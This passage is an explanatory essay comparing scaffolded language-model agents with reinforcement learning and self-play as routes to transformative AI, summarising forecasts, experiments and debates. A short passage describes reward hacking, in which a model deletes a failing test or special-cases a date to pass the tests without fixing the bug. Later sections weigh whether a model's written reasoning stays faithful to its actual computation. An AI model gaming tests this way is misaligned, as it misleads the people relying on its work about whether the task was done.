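# Scaffolded language models or reinforcement learning with self-play: which route leads to transformative AI

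## The two routes and the terms they need

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. None exists yet, and forecasters disagree about what kind of system will be the first. Some expect it to be a language model, a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of human writing, turned into an agent by ordinary software around it. This software gives the model instructions, carries out the commands it writes and keeps track of the work. Others expect the decisive abilities to come from very large runs of reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error, perhaps with the system playing against itself. The disagreement matters for safety because people can read much of what passes between a language model and the software around it, while the habits a neural network learns by trial and error are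 harder to inspect.

### Transformative AI and AGI

The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives the comparison with the two revolutions as a rough definition, then a more detailed one that a technology can meet in any of three ways. First, AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that brings about the transition. Second, they could do the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. Third, an AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver of the transition.

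The definition sets a higher bar than readers tend to assume. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did. People who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) puts smaller changes in separate levels: nuclear weapons irreversibly changed war, and electricity spread through the whole economy, but neither changed the character of civilisation as farming did.

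Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its thinking, and deliberately leaves out economic effects. It scores ten abilities at 10% each. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57% in total and zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with such a gap might still speed up a few sciences enough to count as transformative, and Karnofsky chose the broader term partly to include such uneven systems. Conversely, an AGI too expensive for anyone to run would transform very little.

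Learning by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, so it could plausibly produce a system that transforms research but fails half the tests for AGI.

### One bug, four methods

Suppose a public library's lending program wrongly fines people who return a book on the day it is due, and a borrower complains. The file that handles fines looks correct because it charges anyone whose return time is later than the due time. The fault is in another file, which stores the due date as midnight at the start of the day, so the program counts a book returned at noon as twelve hours late.

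Researchers use real bugs of this kind as a standard test. In SWE-bench, the best-known collection, each task includes the text of the complaint, a snapshot of the program's code and a set of tests (*SWE-MiniSandbox*, 2026). The AI system submits a change to the code, called a patch, and scripts apply it and run the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a hand-checked selection of 500 tasks from 12 projects.

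In **pretraining**, the first stage, developers show a neural network billions or trillions of examples, mostly things that people have written or made. They adjust its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the complaint and the file about fines, it may well continue with a patch, because its training text contains many complaints followed by patches. It may also continue with a complaint from a second borrower who has the same problem. Any patch would probably change the comparison in the file it was given, which is the wrong place. The base model answers once and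 cannot run the program or correct its answer.

AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, defines a **scaffold** as code built around a language model to extend what it can do, excluding anything that alters the model's internals. Many recent authors write "harness" instead. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, note that some use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it. That distinction does not hold in practice, because the software keeps rebuilding the prompts and tool lists during the run, so the two words can mean the same thing.

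Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four necessary parts:

- a loop of reasoning, action and observation;
- tools for perceiving and changing something outside the model;
- a way of deciding what the model sees at each step;
- some control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model's obedience.

Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. A language model running in such a loop to pursue a task is a language-model agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces the formula "agent = model + harness" to a series of posts by an engineer named Trivedy.

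In the library example, the loop might start with the scaffold sending the model the complaint and a list of permitted commands. The model writes a command that searches the code for "fine", and the scaffold runs it and pastes the result into the next prompt. The model then writes a test in which somebody returns a book at noon on the due date. The test fails, as expected. The model changes the comparison, but the test fails again, this time with an error message showing a due time of 00:00. The model opens the file that sets the due time and corrects it, the tests pass, and the scaffold submits the patch. The model's weights don't change during this process, so the same model will handle the next bug, with no record of this one unless the scaffold has saved notes.

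The gains from scaffolding can be large. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, solved 2.7% of a smaller selection of SWE-bench problems with an early scaffold based on text retrieval, and 28.3% with one that other researchers had optimised for the task, according to Gertler and colleagues. Some of that gain may come from more computation, since an agent that keeps rerunning tests calls the model many more times.

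**Reinforcement learning** changes the model's weights. It is part of post-training, the stage after pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides post-training by the source of the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In preference tuning, it learns to produce answers that score highly with a judge, usually a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. RL from human feedback is the classic version of preference tuning, and it turned base models into polite chatbots. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answers, for instance by running tests.

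To train on bugs, developers collect thousands of them and let the model attempt each one several times in a sealed-off copy of the code. In the plainest set-up an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares the attempts at the same bug. Attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, gets the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

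If two of eight attempts at the library bug succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The training step makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. After thousands of bugs, the model may have a habit of reproducing a fault before editing anything, though nobody wrote that rule. This is end-to-end training, in which the result of the whole task is used to adjust the weights, with no separate mark for each step.

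Under this formula, if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from that bug. Trial and error therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and language models get that initial ability from pretraining. Verma, who worked with one or a few processors, trained a 14-billion-parameter model stably on real repositories but found that it was not learning to fix the bugs, and then turned to distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one.

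The reward also has to measure the right thing. A model that deletes the failing test, or makes an exception for the one date in it, earns a reward of 1 without fixing the bug for borrowers. Earning reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. For bug fixing, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) rates running the tests as the most faithful reward available. But testing whole programs is resource-intensive, and one project, SWE-RL, instead rewarded similarity to a known fix. A repair that works can score low on such a measure if it looks unusual.

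**Self-play** is training in which a system produces its own opponents or problems and improves against them. In a board game, the program plays copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. For code, one copy of a model could break a working program, for example by planting the midnight error, while another copy tries to repair it. The breaker could get the most reward when the repairer succeeds only some of the time. The number of problems then doesn't depend on how many bugs people have reported. Self-play is one way to organise reinforcement learning (RL), and plenty of RL on language models doesn't use it.

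### Three questions inside one debate

People who debate "scaffolds versus RL" are often debating three questions at once, and answering one does not settle the others.

Researchers can test whether an added ability comes from a model's weights or from the software around them, called a scaffold or harness, by changing one and keeping the other fixed. An improvement to the scaffold is available to the next model as soon as it is released, while an improvement to the weights remains when the model is moved to a simpler scaffold. Ability can also move from the scaffold into the weights if developers fine-tune a model on records of an agent's successful runs. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) blurs the distinction further with a system that trains a model's weights while the model solves tasks and edits its own harness.

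A system can learn from human data or from its own experience, and changing its weights can involve either. Supervised fine-tuning can consist entirely of copying people. RL from human feedback falls in between, because the model produces the answers but the scores are based on human preferences. With verifiable rewards, a program scores the answers, although people usually chose the tasks and wrote the tests. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, argues that most of what models trained this way know still comes from pretraining on human-curated data, and that RL refines how they reason with it.

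Some researchers want to train systems without any human data. David Silver, who led RL research at Google DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from experience and play without imitating people. Kahn (2026) reported a $5 billion valuation in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The company has no product yet, so its funding is evidence only of what some investors believe about the method.

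*Does the spending go to training or to inference?* Training compute is the computation that goes into making a model, and inference compute is what goes into running it. A developer can spend more on inference by letting the model write a longer chain of thought (the reasoning it sets down before its answer), by running an agent for longer, or by trying many times. For repeated attempts the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

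pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

so a model that fixes the library bug one time in ten has about a 65% chance of fixing it at least once in ten tries. Somebody, or some test, must still pick out the try that worked. For agents on long jobs a common measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time.

The third question is the easiest to mistake for the first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. This is weaker evidence for scaffolds than it may seem, because many of the gains came from reasoning models. These models learned in training to make good use of a long chain of thought, and they can use a lot of computation for inference with hardly any scaffold.

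### Five kinds of system

| System | Where the added ability sits | What it learns from | Where the extra spending goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model in a scaffold | Software | Human data | Inference |
| Chatbot tuned on human preferences | Weights | Human data and human verdicts | Training |
| Reasoning model trained with RL | Weights | Human data, then its own attempts | Training and inference |
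| Reasoning model in a scaffold | Weights and software | Human data, then its own attempts | Training and inference |
| Self-play learner with no human data | Weights | Its own experience | Mostly training |

The first and last rows are the pure forms of the two routes, and few systems match either. AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, is close to the first, but GPT-4 had already been through preference tuning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 game-playing program, fits the last because it learned from games against itself, whereas its predecessor AlphaGo started from human games. Even AlphaZero used some computation during play to search through possible moves.

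Today's leading agents belong in the fourth row, where the two routes are hard to separate even in principle. Developers post-train models with particular harnesses, as Gertler and colleagues point out, so the scaffold is part of the training environment. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a system named Polar, which ran reinforcement learning on one model through several existing coding harnesses. The model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness its own developer makes for it, and 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex. One plausible reading is that the model was already adapted to Qwen Code and had little left to learn there.

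An agent's score, *S*(*w*, *h*), depends on its weights *w* and its harness *h*. The gain from RL is *S*(new *w*, *h*) − *S*(old *w*, *h*), and Polar's results show how much this gain can vary with *h*. So there may be no fixed percentage of an agent's ability that comes from its training rather than its harness.

Forecasters can still disagree about which ingredient will supply the decisive gains from here on. If it is the scaffold, engineers would keep making agents much more capable even if they could never change a model's weights again, perhaps all the way to transformative AI. If it is RL, better-trained models in a simple loop should keep overtaking older models in elaborate scaffolds, and scaffolds should get simpler over time. A third possibility is that pretraining supplies most of the capability and both routes are ways of drawing it out.

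## Theoretical arguments for each route

Most of the arguments for either route date from 2023, when GPT-4 was new, the first programs that ran it in a loop mostly failed, and hardly any public experiments compared the two routes. People therefore reasoned from costs, the history of AI and how language models learn. A few also made predictions specific enough to check.

### The case for scaffolds

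One argument concerns cost. It came up in July 2023, in an online exchange between Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Another participant argued roughly as follows:

1. Training a model end to end on a new kind of task is expensive, while running an existing model is cheap.
2. A scaffold can turn extra runs into better performance.
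3. So for many tasks, somebody will put together a clumsy scaffold that does the job passably before anyone trains a model that does it well.

Running a model was cheap in mid-2023, when the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt calculated that GPT-4 cost about ten cents for as much text as a person types in ten minutes, or 60 cents an hour. Suppose that training a model to handle insurance claims costs $10 million, after which each claim costs $1. A scaffold around a model without that training makes so many calls that each claim costs $50. The scaffold is still cheaper for roughly the first 200,000 claims. A small insurer may never handle that many, but a company selling the system to every insurer soon would. The argument is therefore much better evidence about which route reaches an ability first than about which one stays ahead.

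The participant's example was Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by reading a text description of the game and writing code to act in it. The Voyager paper showed that several parts of the scaffold mattered to how well the agent played. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that it reflected outsiders' limited access to GPT-4, since they could write software around the model but could not retrain it. If OpenAI wanted a good Minecraft player, he guessed, it would do a lot of reinforcement learning and add a simple scaffold that contributed little. This is a strong reply, because the companies with the best models can also train them. The participant also thought the scaffold's advantage might mostly disappear at some level of ability, especially for insights that draw on a lot of information at once and are hard to split into smaller tasks.

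Christiano argued that language models can imitate many single steps of human thinking because they learn from text in which people explain, plan and check their work. People already complete large tasks by dividing them into steps that somebody understands. If a scaffold can combine imitated steps in the same way, the system could do much more than the model can in one answer. Chain of thought, which was already raising scores, seemed to him to come almost entirely from copying the way people reason in writing.

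Cotton-Barratt gave a mechanical reason to expect gains of this kind. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, enough to recall a great deal but not to do much new thinking. A scaffold runs the model many more times and gives it the right material each time. He also pointed out that a scaffold can contain any program, so the model inside it doesn't limit what the whole system can do in principle, though he called the extreme version wildly impractical. Models could also help write better scaffolds. Whether that would lead to runaway improvement depends on how quickly the returns diminish, and he guessed, without much confidence, that it would not.

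Composition lets errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. If a check catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, the figure rises to about 90%. Much therefore depends on having good checks, which are easier to write for software than for business strategy. Cotton-Barratt compared the models of 2023 to a huge workforce of experts who are all a bit drunk. He also worried that good researchers often begin with a wordless sense of the problem before finding language to describe it. Text about research mostly leaves out that wordless stage.

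Habryka doubted that models think in human steps. When he used Codex, OpenAI's programming model, it solved problems in one go, faster than he could type and in a way that seemed alien to him as a programmer. Christiano answered that people had written down nearly all the facts these models used.

Christiano also argued that if companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, and agents matter to overall performance, then spending a little more on agents should improve performance a lot. Researchers would find the easy gains first, and progress would then slow. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents in 2023 would slow later progress by half a day, and thought any figure from zero to 0.9 of a day was reasonable.

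Low spending on a method is a reason to expect cheap gains from it, but this reasoning favoured self-play just as much as scaffolding, since both received little money compared with pretraining. Patel (2023) wrote in *Will scaling work?* that researchers at the big laboratories were confident of getting self-play to work for language models because they had so many untried ideas. Christiano himself expected general inventions like AutoGPT's loop to matter less than the dull work of fitting products to particular industries.

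### Why imitation might stall near human level

People who expect very rapid AI progress often argue that human ability is not a special point on the scale, so a system that races up to it will race past it. Cotton-Barratt's reply, also from 2023, applies to base models:

1. A base model improves by predicting human writing more accurately.
2. Predicting human writing well reproduces the abilities of the people who wrote it, including the best of them if the prompt calls for that.
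3. So gains from this source should slow down somewhere near the best human performance, and further progress needs another mechanism.

He made an exception for abilities that belong to the training process itself, such as finding patterns in data. These are not tied to human level, whereas a model's knowledge of the law is, because it comes from lawyers.

One commenter objected that the limit of next-token prediction is superintelligence, because predicting text perfectly would require modeling everything that produces it. Some of the training text, such as the output of statistical programs, is also beyond what any unaided person could predict, so a model that could predict it would already be superhuman in a narrow way. Cotton-Barratt partly agreed. His essay describes an ideal predictor of all human writing that might know more than humanity does, because it could tell which scientific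 theories people would plausibly arrive at next. But nobody can build such a predictor with finite text and computation. He claimed only that the trend would slow near human level, because the mechanism behind it would stop working and its replacements would probably be slower. The objection is right about the limit but does little to weaken his forecast about real training runs.

His candidates for the replacement were fine-tuning on tasks with a clear measure of success, and scaffolds that give a model time to reflect. The two could work in a cycle, in which a model reflects at length, developers train the next model to give the improved answers immediately, and the new model then reflects in turn. He guessed that each round would cost between $100 million and $100 billion and might be worth years or decades of human progress in how to think, though he stressed that both guesses were rough.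 So the limits of imitation are a reason to add something to pretraining, not to start without it.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) made a stronger version of the argument. They wrote that in mathematics, coding and science, developers had used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon would, and that this data did not contain new theorems or technologies.

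"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that training on human judgments also limits what an agent can learn. If an expert scores an agent's proposals before anyone tries them, the agent cannot learn a strategy that the expert underrates. The alternative is feedback based on results. For example, instead of having an expert judge a cake recipe, someone could eat the cake and report whether it was good. Both involve a human opinion, but only the second depends on what the recipe produced.

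### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for learning over hand-built structure is older than any of these. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and saw one pattern repeat itself. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reasons as follows:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows, while knowledge that researchers build in by hand helps at first and then levels off.
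3. Built-in knowledge also complicates a system and takes up time that researchers could have spent on general methods.
4. So in the long run, general methods that use a lot of computation win by a large margin.

Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" draws mainly on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, search combined with self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

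The same argument applies to agents. A scaffold that makes a model reproduce a bug before editing any code builds in a practice that someone thought was good. Training can produce the same habit, along with others that nobody thought of. On this view, training will replace elaborate scaffolds, much as more general methods replaced hand-written heuristics in chess.

Sutton's bitter lesson counts against detailed, hand-written workflows, but it is a weak argument against a plain loop with a large budget. Search is one of his two favoured methods, and a scaffold that runs a model a thousand times and keeps the best result is doing a kind of search. Sutton also grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, which may be what counts if the first transformative AI arrives within a few years. Cotton-Barratt added that developers could automate scaffold design too, by having language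 models propose readable scaffolds and keeping those that perform best.

The history Sutton describes is also less one-sided than his conclusion suggests. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. Some hand-built structure evidently lasts if it is simple and general enough, and a scaffold that runs a model in a loop with a command line and a notes file might qualify.

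Language models fit Sutton's lesson only in part. They owe their success to a general learning method and enormous computation, and Transformer presents them as an example of the lesson. But Sutton ended his essay by asking for agents that can discover as people can, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered, and a base model contains a great deal of that.

### Experience and where its rewards come from

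In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver predict that data from experience will eventually far exceed human data. They argue that a strong agent will outgrow any fixed collection of data, so it needs data that improve as it does. Its own interactions with the world provide such data, and the world contains countless measurable results to learn from, such as costs, exam marks and energy use.

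Silver and Sutton expect such agents to differ from chatbots in four ways. The agents would learn over years instead of starting afresh in each conversation. They would act through computers and instruments as well as dialogue. Their rewards would come from the measured consequences of their actions. They might also reason in forms other than human language, which Silver and Sutton think is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought.

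Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then produced a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. Because AlphaProof started with human proofs, it is better evidence for learning from experience after imitation than for learning from experience alone.

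Silver and Sutton acknowledge the main objection to RL, that it has already been tried and fell short. By 2019, RL agents had mastered Go, StarCraft II and other games, but they never made the jump from simulators with one precise reward to open-ended problems where the reward is unclear. Language models took over because human text covers an enormous variety of tasks. Silver and Sutton believe that conditions have changed because agents can now use computers as people do, and because a neural network could translate a user's wishes into measurable rewards. If a user asks to get fitter, for example, the reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later feedback would correct the formula if it turned out to be wrong.

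That explains what to reward better than it explains where the system will practise. A proof checker can reliably judge any number of attempts, and failed attempts do no harm. Advice about health takes weeks or months to show results. A company with a hundred million users could in principle collect as many results in a month as AlphaProof had proofs, but each result would be noisy, and the failures would affect real people. Driving gives some idea of how much practice a system might need. Transformer reports that Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, while the article's writer needed only 50 supervised hours to qualify for her licence.

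Simulators would help, and people are trying to build them. In October 2026 a startup called Plato raised $16 million to create simulated workplaces where agents can practise jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Another approach is to train a neural network to generate the practice world. Google's Genie 3 does this from a text prompt, but according to Transformer, agents can spend only a few minutes in its worlds and do little beyond walking and jumping. Office software is much easier to imitate than a hospital or a sales negotiation, so RL will probably reach office work first.

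Silver and Sutton's definition of reinforcement learning also makes the two routes harder to distinguish. In a footnote, they define an RL algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, by any means, including changing its weights or adapting within a conversation. By that definition, a language-model agent that reads an error message and tries something else is already learning from experience, so their forecast could come true through better scaffolds.

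### Language models that learn from their own work

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in 2023 that language models could not make discovery after discovery as people do until someone found an open-ended way to improve their weights without new material from outside. He thought this problem was more basic than a lack of data. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, and AlphaZero improved for as long as it kept playing. A language model could do clever things with the text in front of it, but it lost those gains when the text was gone. More training passes over the same data soon stopped helping. Training a model on its own answers had worked once or twice, but Byrnes expected it to go badly wrong if repeated indefinitely.

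To show what pretraining lacked, Byrnes asked readers to imagine spending a week trying to think up a good AI experiment. In one version, they must read randomly chosen AI papers at exactly one second per word. In the other, they may reread, follow up whatever looks promising, or sit and think. Almost anyone would do far better in the second version, and Byrnes thought pretraining resembled the first.

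The main reply to him was that open-ended learning matters only once human data run out, and that until then predicting more text is a more efficient way to improve models. After that, developers could have models practise proving theorems. The respondent guessed that this would take less than 100 times as much computation as learning from human data, and perhaps only five times as much. Both sides agreed that current methods learn far less efficiently than brains, but they disagreed about whether open-ended learning would arrive as a single sudden advance or as one of a long series of improvements.

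A different participant said that a system can teach itself only in areas where it judges answers better than it produces them. In those areas, it can generate many answers and train on the good ones until it reaches the limit of its judgement. Games and mathematics meet this condition easily.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thought that language models met this condition much more widely. He wrote his essay as a debate between a believer in scaling and a sceptic, and the believer's case rests on two premises. The first is that once a base model gets a hard problem right even one time in a hundred, RL can reward that success, and the rate may climb to ten in a hundred and then ninety. The developers then move on to longer problems. The second is that the model only needs to be better at criticising reasoning than at inventing it, which seemed to be true of GPT-4, and doesn't have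 to judge its own work perfectly. The believer concludes that models could produce the training data that the internet cannot supply.

The sceptic in Patel's essay has a good answer to this, which is that there may be too little training data. An AI able to write a scientific paper might need a training run of 10³⁵ operations, and at the usual ratio of data to computation, that would take about 100,000 times more text than seemed to exist. RL and self-play had so far only brought out abilities that models already had, and nobody had publicly shown that these methods could add new ones. If they couldn't, the sceptic saw no other way around the shortage.

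Part of the believer's case has since held up. Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to RL with verifiable rewards, so the loop Patel described does work where a program can check the answers. That also weakens Byrnes's claim as he put it in 2023, since models now improve their weights by working on problems. His larger point remains open, because people still choose most of the problems and a released model normally stops learning.

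### What Christiano and Habryka predicted

In their exchange, Christiano and Habryka turned these general arguments into predictions. Christiano wanted evaluators to publish more of what they learned about language-model agents, partly because he considered agents with readable parts a relatively safe way to build powerful AI. Habryka objected that such agents did not really exist. He wrote that AutoGPT did not work and that developers would build working agents by training them end to end in complicated, sometimes game-like environments until they could plan over long periods.

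Christiano conceded that complex agents added only a little in 2023, but he thought the trend would soon make them important and offered to bet on it. Habryka distinguished good prompting from true decomposition, in which one process hands part of a problem to another and gets an answer back. He said he had looked for a natural task where decomposition beat a good prompt and had not found one. Later in the discussion, he accepted Voyager as the first good example.

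| Question | Christiano | Habryka | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much will end-to-end training add? | At most a marginal gain, probably smaller than that from RL on human feedback | A big gain, as his best guess; developers will rely on it, with simple scaffolds | The same model before and after such training, in the same scaffold |
| Will splitting up tasks help? | 50% chance that it obviously helps, by about as much as chain of thought, when each process sees only its own part | The field will probably not develop in this direction | Split and unsplit versions with equal computation |
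| Will written reasoning and tools keep their value? | Yes; the gaps between a snap answer, chain of thought and tool use will widen | Internal processes will take over from written reasoning; no strong view on tools | The size of each gap on hard problems, from one generation of models to the next |
| Will people be able to follow the work? | Models trained on results will still use steps, subtasks and tools that look familiar to people | Written reasoning will become less faithful; code for subtasks will become less readable, though he would not bet on the code | Whether people can follow the reasoning, and separately whether it matches what the model computed |

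Some of these predictions conflict less than they appear to. Christiano also expected written reasoning to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, because a stronger model can answer them without it. He predicted only that the steps would be comprehensible on the surface. Both men would be right if a model wrote readable reasoning that did not reflect how it reached its answer.

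The gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after chain of thought also depends on the choice of problems. In a later round, another participant claimed that research had largely refuted Habryka's prediction about internal reasoning, saying that language models were poor at combining even two facts unless they wrote down the intermediate step. Habryka replied that models answer most questions correctly when they must do so immediately, and need visible reasoning only at the edge of their ability. He added that the reasoning of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek was already becoming strange, and that he would happily bet on seeing more of this. On his account, the gap could close for every problem we have today and still be large for the hardest problems of each new generation.

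The clearest disagreement is about end-to-end training. Christiano and Habryka both expected developers to need RL, but Christiano bet that rewarding final outcomes would add little, while Habryka bet that it would add a lot. When another participant asked why developers should not rely on chain of thought alone, Christiano said that such systems would probably lose to their competitors. He proposed using chain of thought and decomposition to get better results, then training the model to produce those results directly. This training could itself be RL, as long as an overseer scored each action on its merits and not on its outcome. He thought using RL this way would cut the chance of falling hopelessly behind by perhaps 30%, compared with having the model only imitate the better results.

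### What the arguments imply for timelines

If scaffolded language models are enough, transformative AI could come soon, because the models already exist and the remaining work is engineering. Cotton-Barratt thought in 2023 that most of the technology for automating expert advice and management already existed, and that people would spend the next five to ten years putting it to use. He thought research, and the ability to form and carry out plans, would most likely be fully automated between 2028 and 2038. He also expected several years of transformative growth before anything stranger happened, since progress through imitation would slow near human level.

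Byrnes gave no date for open-ended learning, which might need only more scale or might need a new kind of system. But he expected rapid change once somebody got it to work, because AlphaZero had gone from nothing to superhuman play in days. A participant in that discussion offered a calculation that suggests slower change. Suppose a person takes a week to design an AI experiment with a 50% chance of success, and an AI system takes an hour to design one with a 75% chance. If each experiment then runs for three weeks, the person averages one success every 56 days and the system one every 28. The system is only twice as productive, even though it designs experiments in a tiny fraction of the time. Anyone who could afford the computers could improve on that by running many experiments at once.

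Patel's forecast depends most directly on whether models can bootstrap themselves. He gave a 70% chance that larger models, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right and language models and anything like them would not lead to AGI.

The most detailed attempt to connect the arrival date of transformative AI with the size of a training run is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. The report is known by its method, "biological anchors". Cotra used facts about biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then asked when somebody would be able to afford it, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. Her estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, the computation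 of all animal brains over the course of evolution.

Between these she put estimates based on neural networks, which multiply three quantities:

training computation = (computation per second of the model's thinking) × (seconds of thinking per training example) × (number of examples).

The choice of route affects the middle quantity, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. A model trained on next-token prediction gets feedback almost immediately, while an agent that learns only from the final result of a project may have to work for a week before it gets any. With the other two quantities fixed, going from one-minute to one-week examples multiplies the computation needed for training by about 10,000. If the computation available for training doubled every year, that would move the forecast date back by 13 years. Cotra's horizons ranged from seconds to decades.

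This gives Christiano's side an argument he did not make in the exchange. Scoring each step of a task separately shortens the horizon, so training on good steps should need much less computation than training on final outcomes alone. Pretraining also helps, because a pretrained model needs fewer examples.

In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. One reason was that she had lowered the bar for what would count, since AI that could automate AI research might bring about the rest. Another was that training on short examples now seemed more likely to be enough, which made long-horizon RL look less necessary. Her biological anchors do not model scaffolds explicitly. In that framework, an agent that gets more out of a given model would only reduce the size of the training run needed for the same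 effect.

### Investors and researchers

Two companies, one run by Sutton and the other by his former doctoral student Silver, are now testing the argument from experience with investors' money. According to Kahn, Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised the largest seed investment ever in Europe. It has since hired four former DeepMind researchers, three of whom worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the program that mastered StarCraft II. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital describes the company's goal as a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs without any pretraining. This goes well beyond AlphaProof, which started from human proofs.

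Sutton left a startup in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he called deep learning's current methods "weak and inefficient" at the time and said they needed fundamentally new ideas. A year earlier, he and Silver had written that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was a strong enough foundation. Oak Lab announced funding in November. *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (Nichols, 2026) names Sequoia, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners as the lead investors, but the amount is not public.

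Ineffable and Oak Lab disagree about simulators. Sequoia writes that Ineffable's agent will learn in "a world built to teach it". In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the Oak Lab founders defend what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep correcting its approximations for as long as it runs. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. They also want a system with a trillion parameters that learns continually on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. By contrast, Ineffable has chosen Google Cloud and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Sequoia has invested in both companies.

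Many researchers share the doubts about scaling. AAAI, a scientific society for AI, published a survey of 475 people in March 2025, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is weaker evidence for the experience route than it looks, because respondents could count RL on language models as either a current approach or a new one, and they answered before RL had brought most of its progress in these models. The question was also about AGI, and transformative AI might not need to be that general.

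The largest survey of forecasts, which the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The question did not specify how the machines would be built.

Leaders of the field disagree about how far scaling language models will go. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling them will not by itself lead to human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to Transformer. The same article reports that most leading researchers expect more data and computation to keep improving the best models for now. Language models could therefore become transformative before any rival approach is ready.

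## The record of self-play in games

The best evidence that a system can learn without human examples comes from games. Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI built programs that beat the strongest available opponents at Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Dota 2, and reached the top league at StarCraft II. Several of these programs learned without any human games. David Silver's company hopes to repeat that success across a far wider range of abilities, so it matters what the method needed to work.

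### The AlphaGo Zero loop

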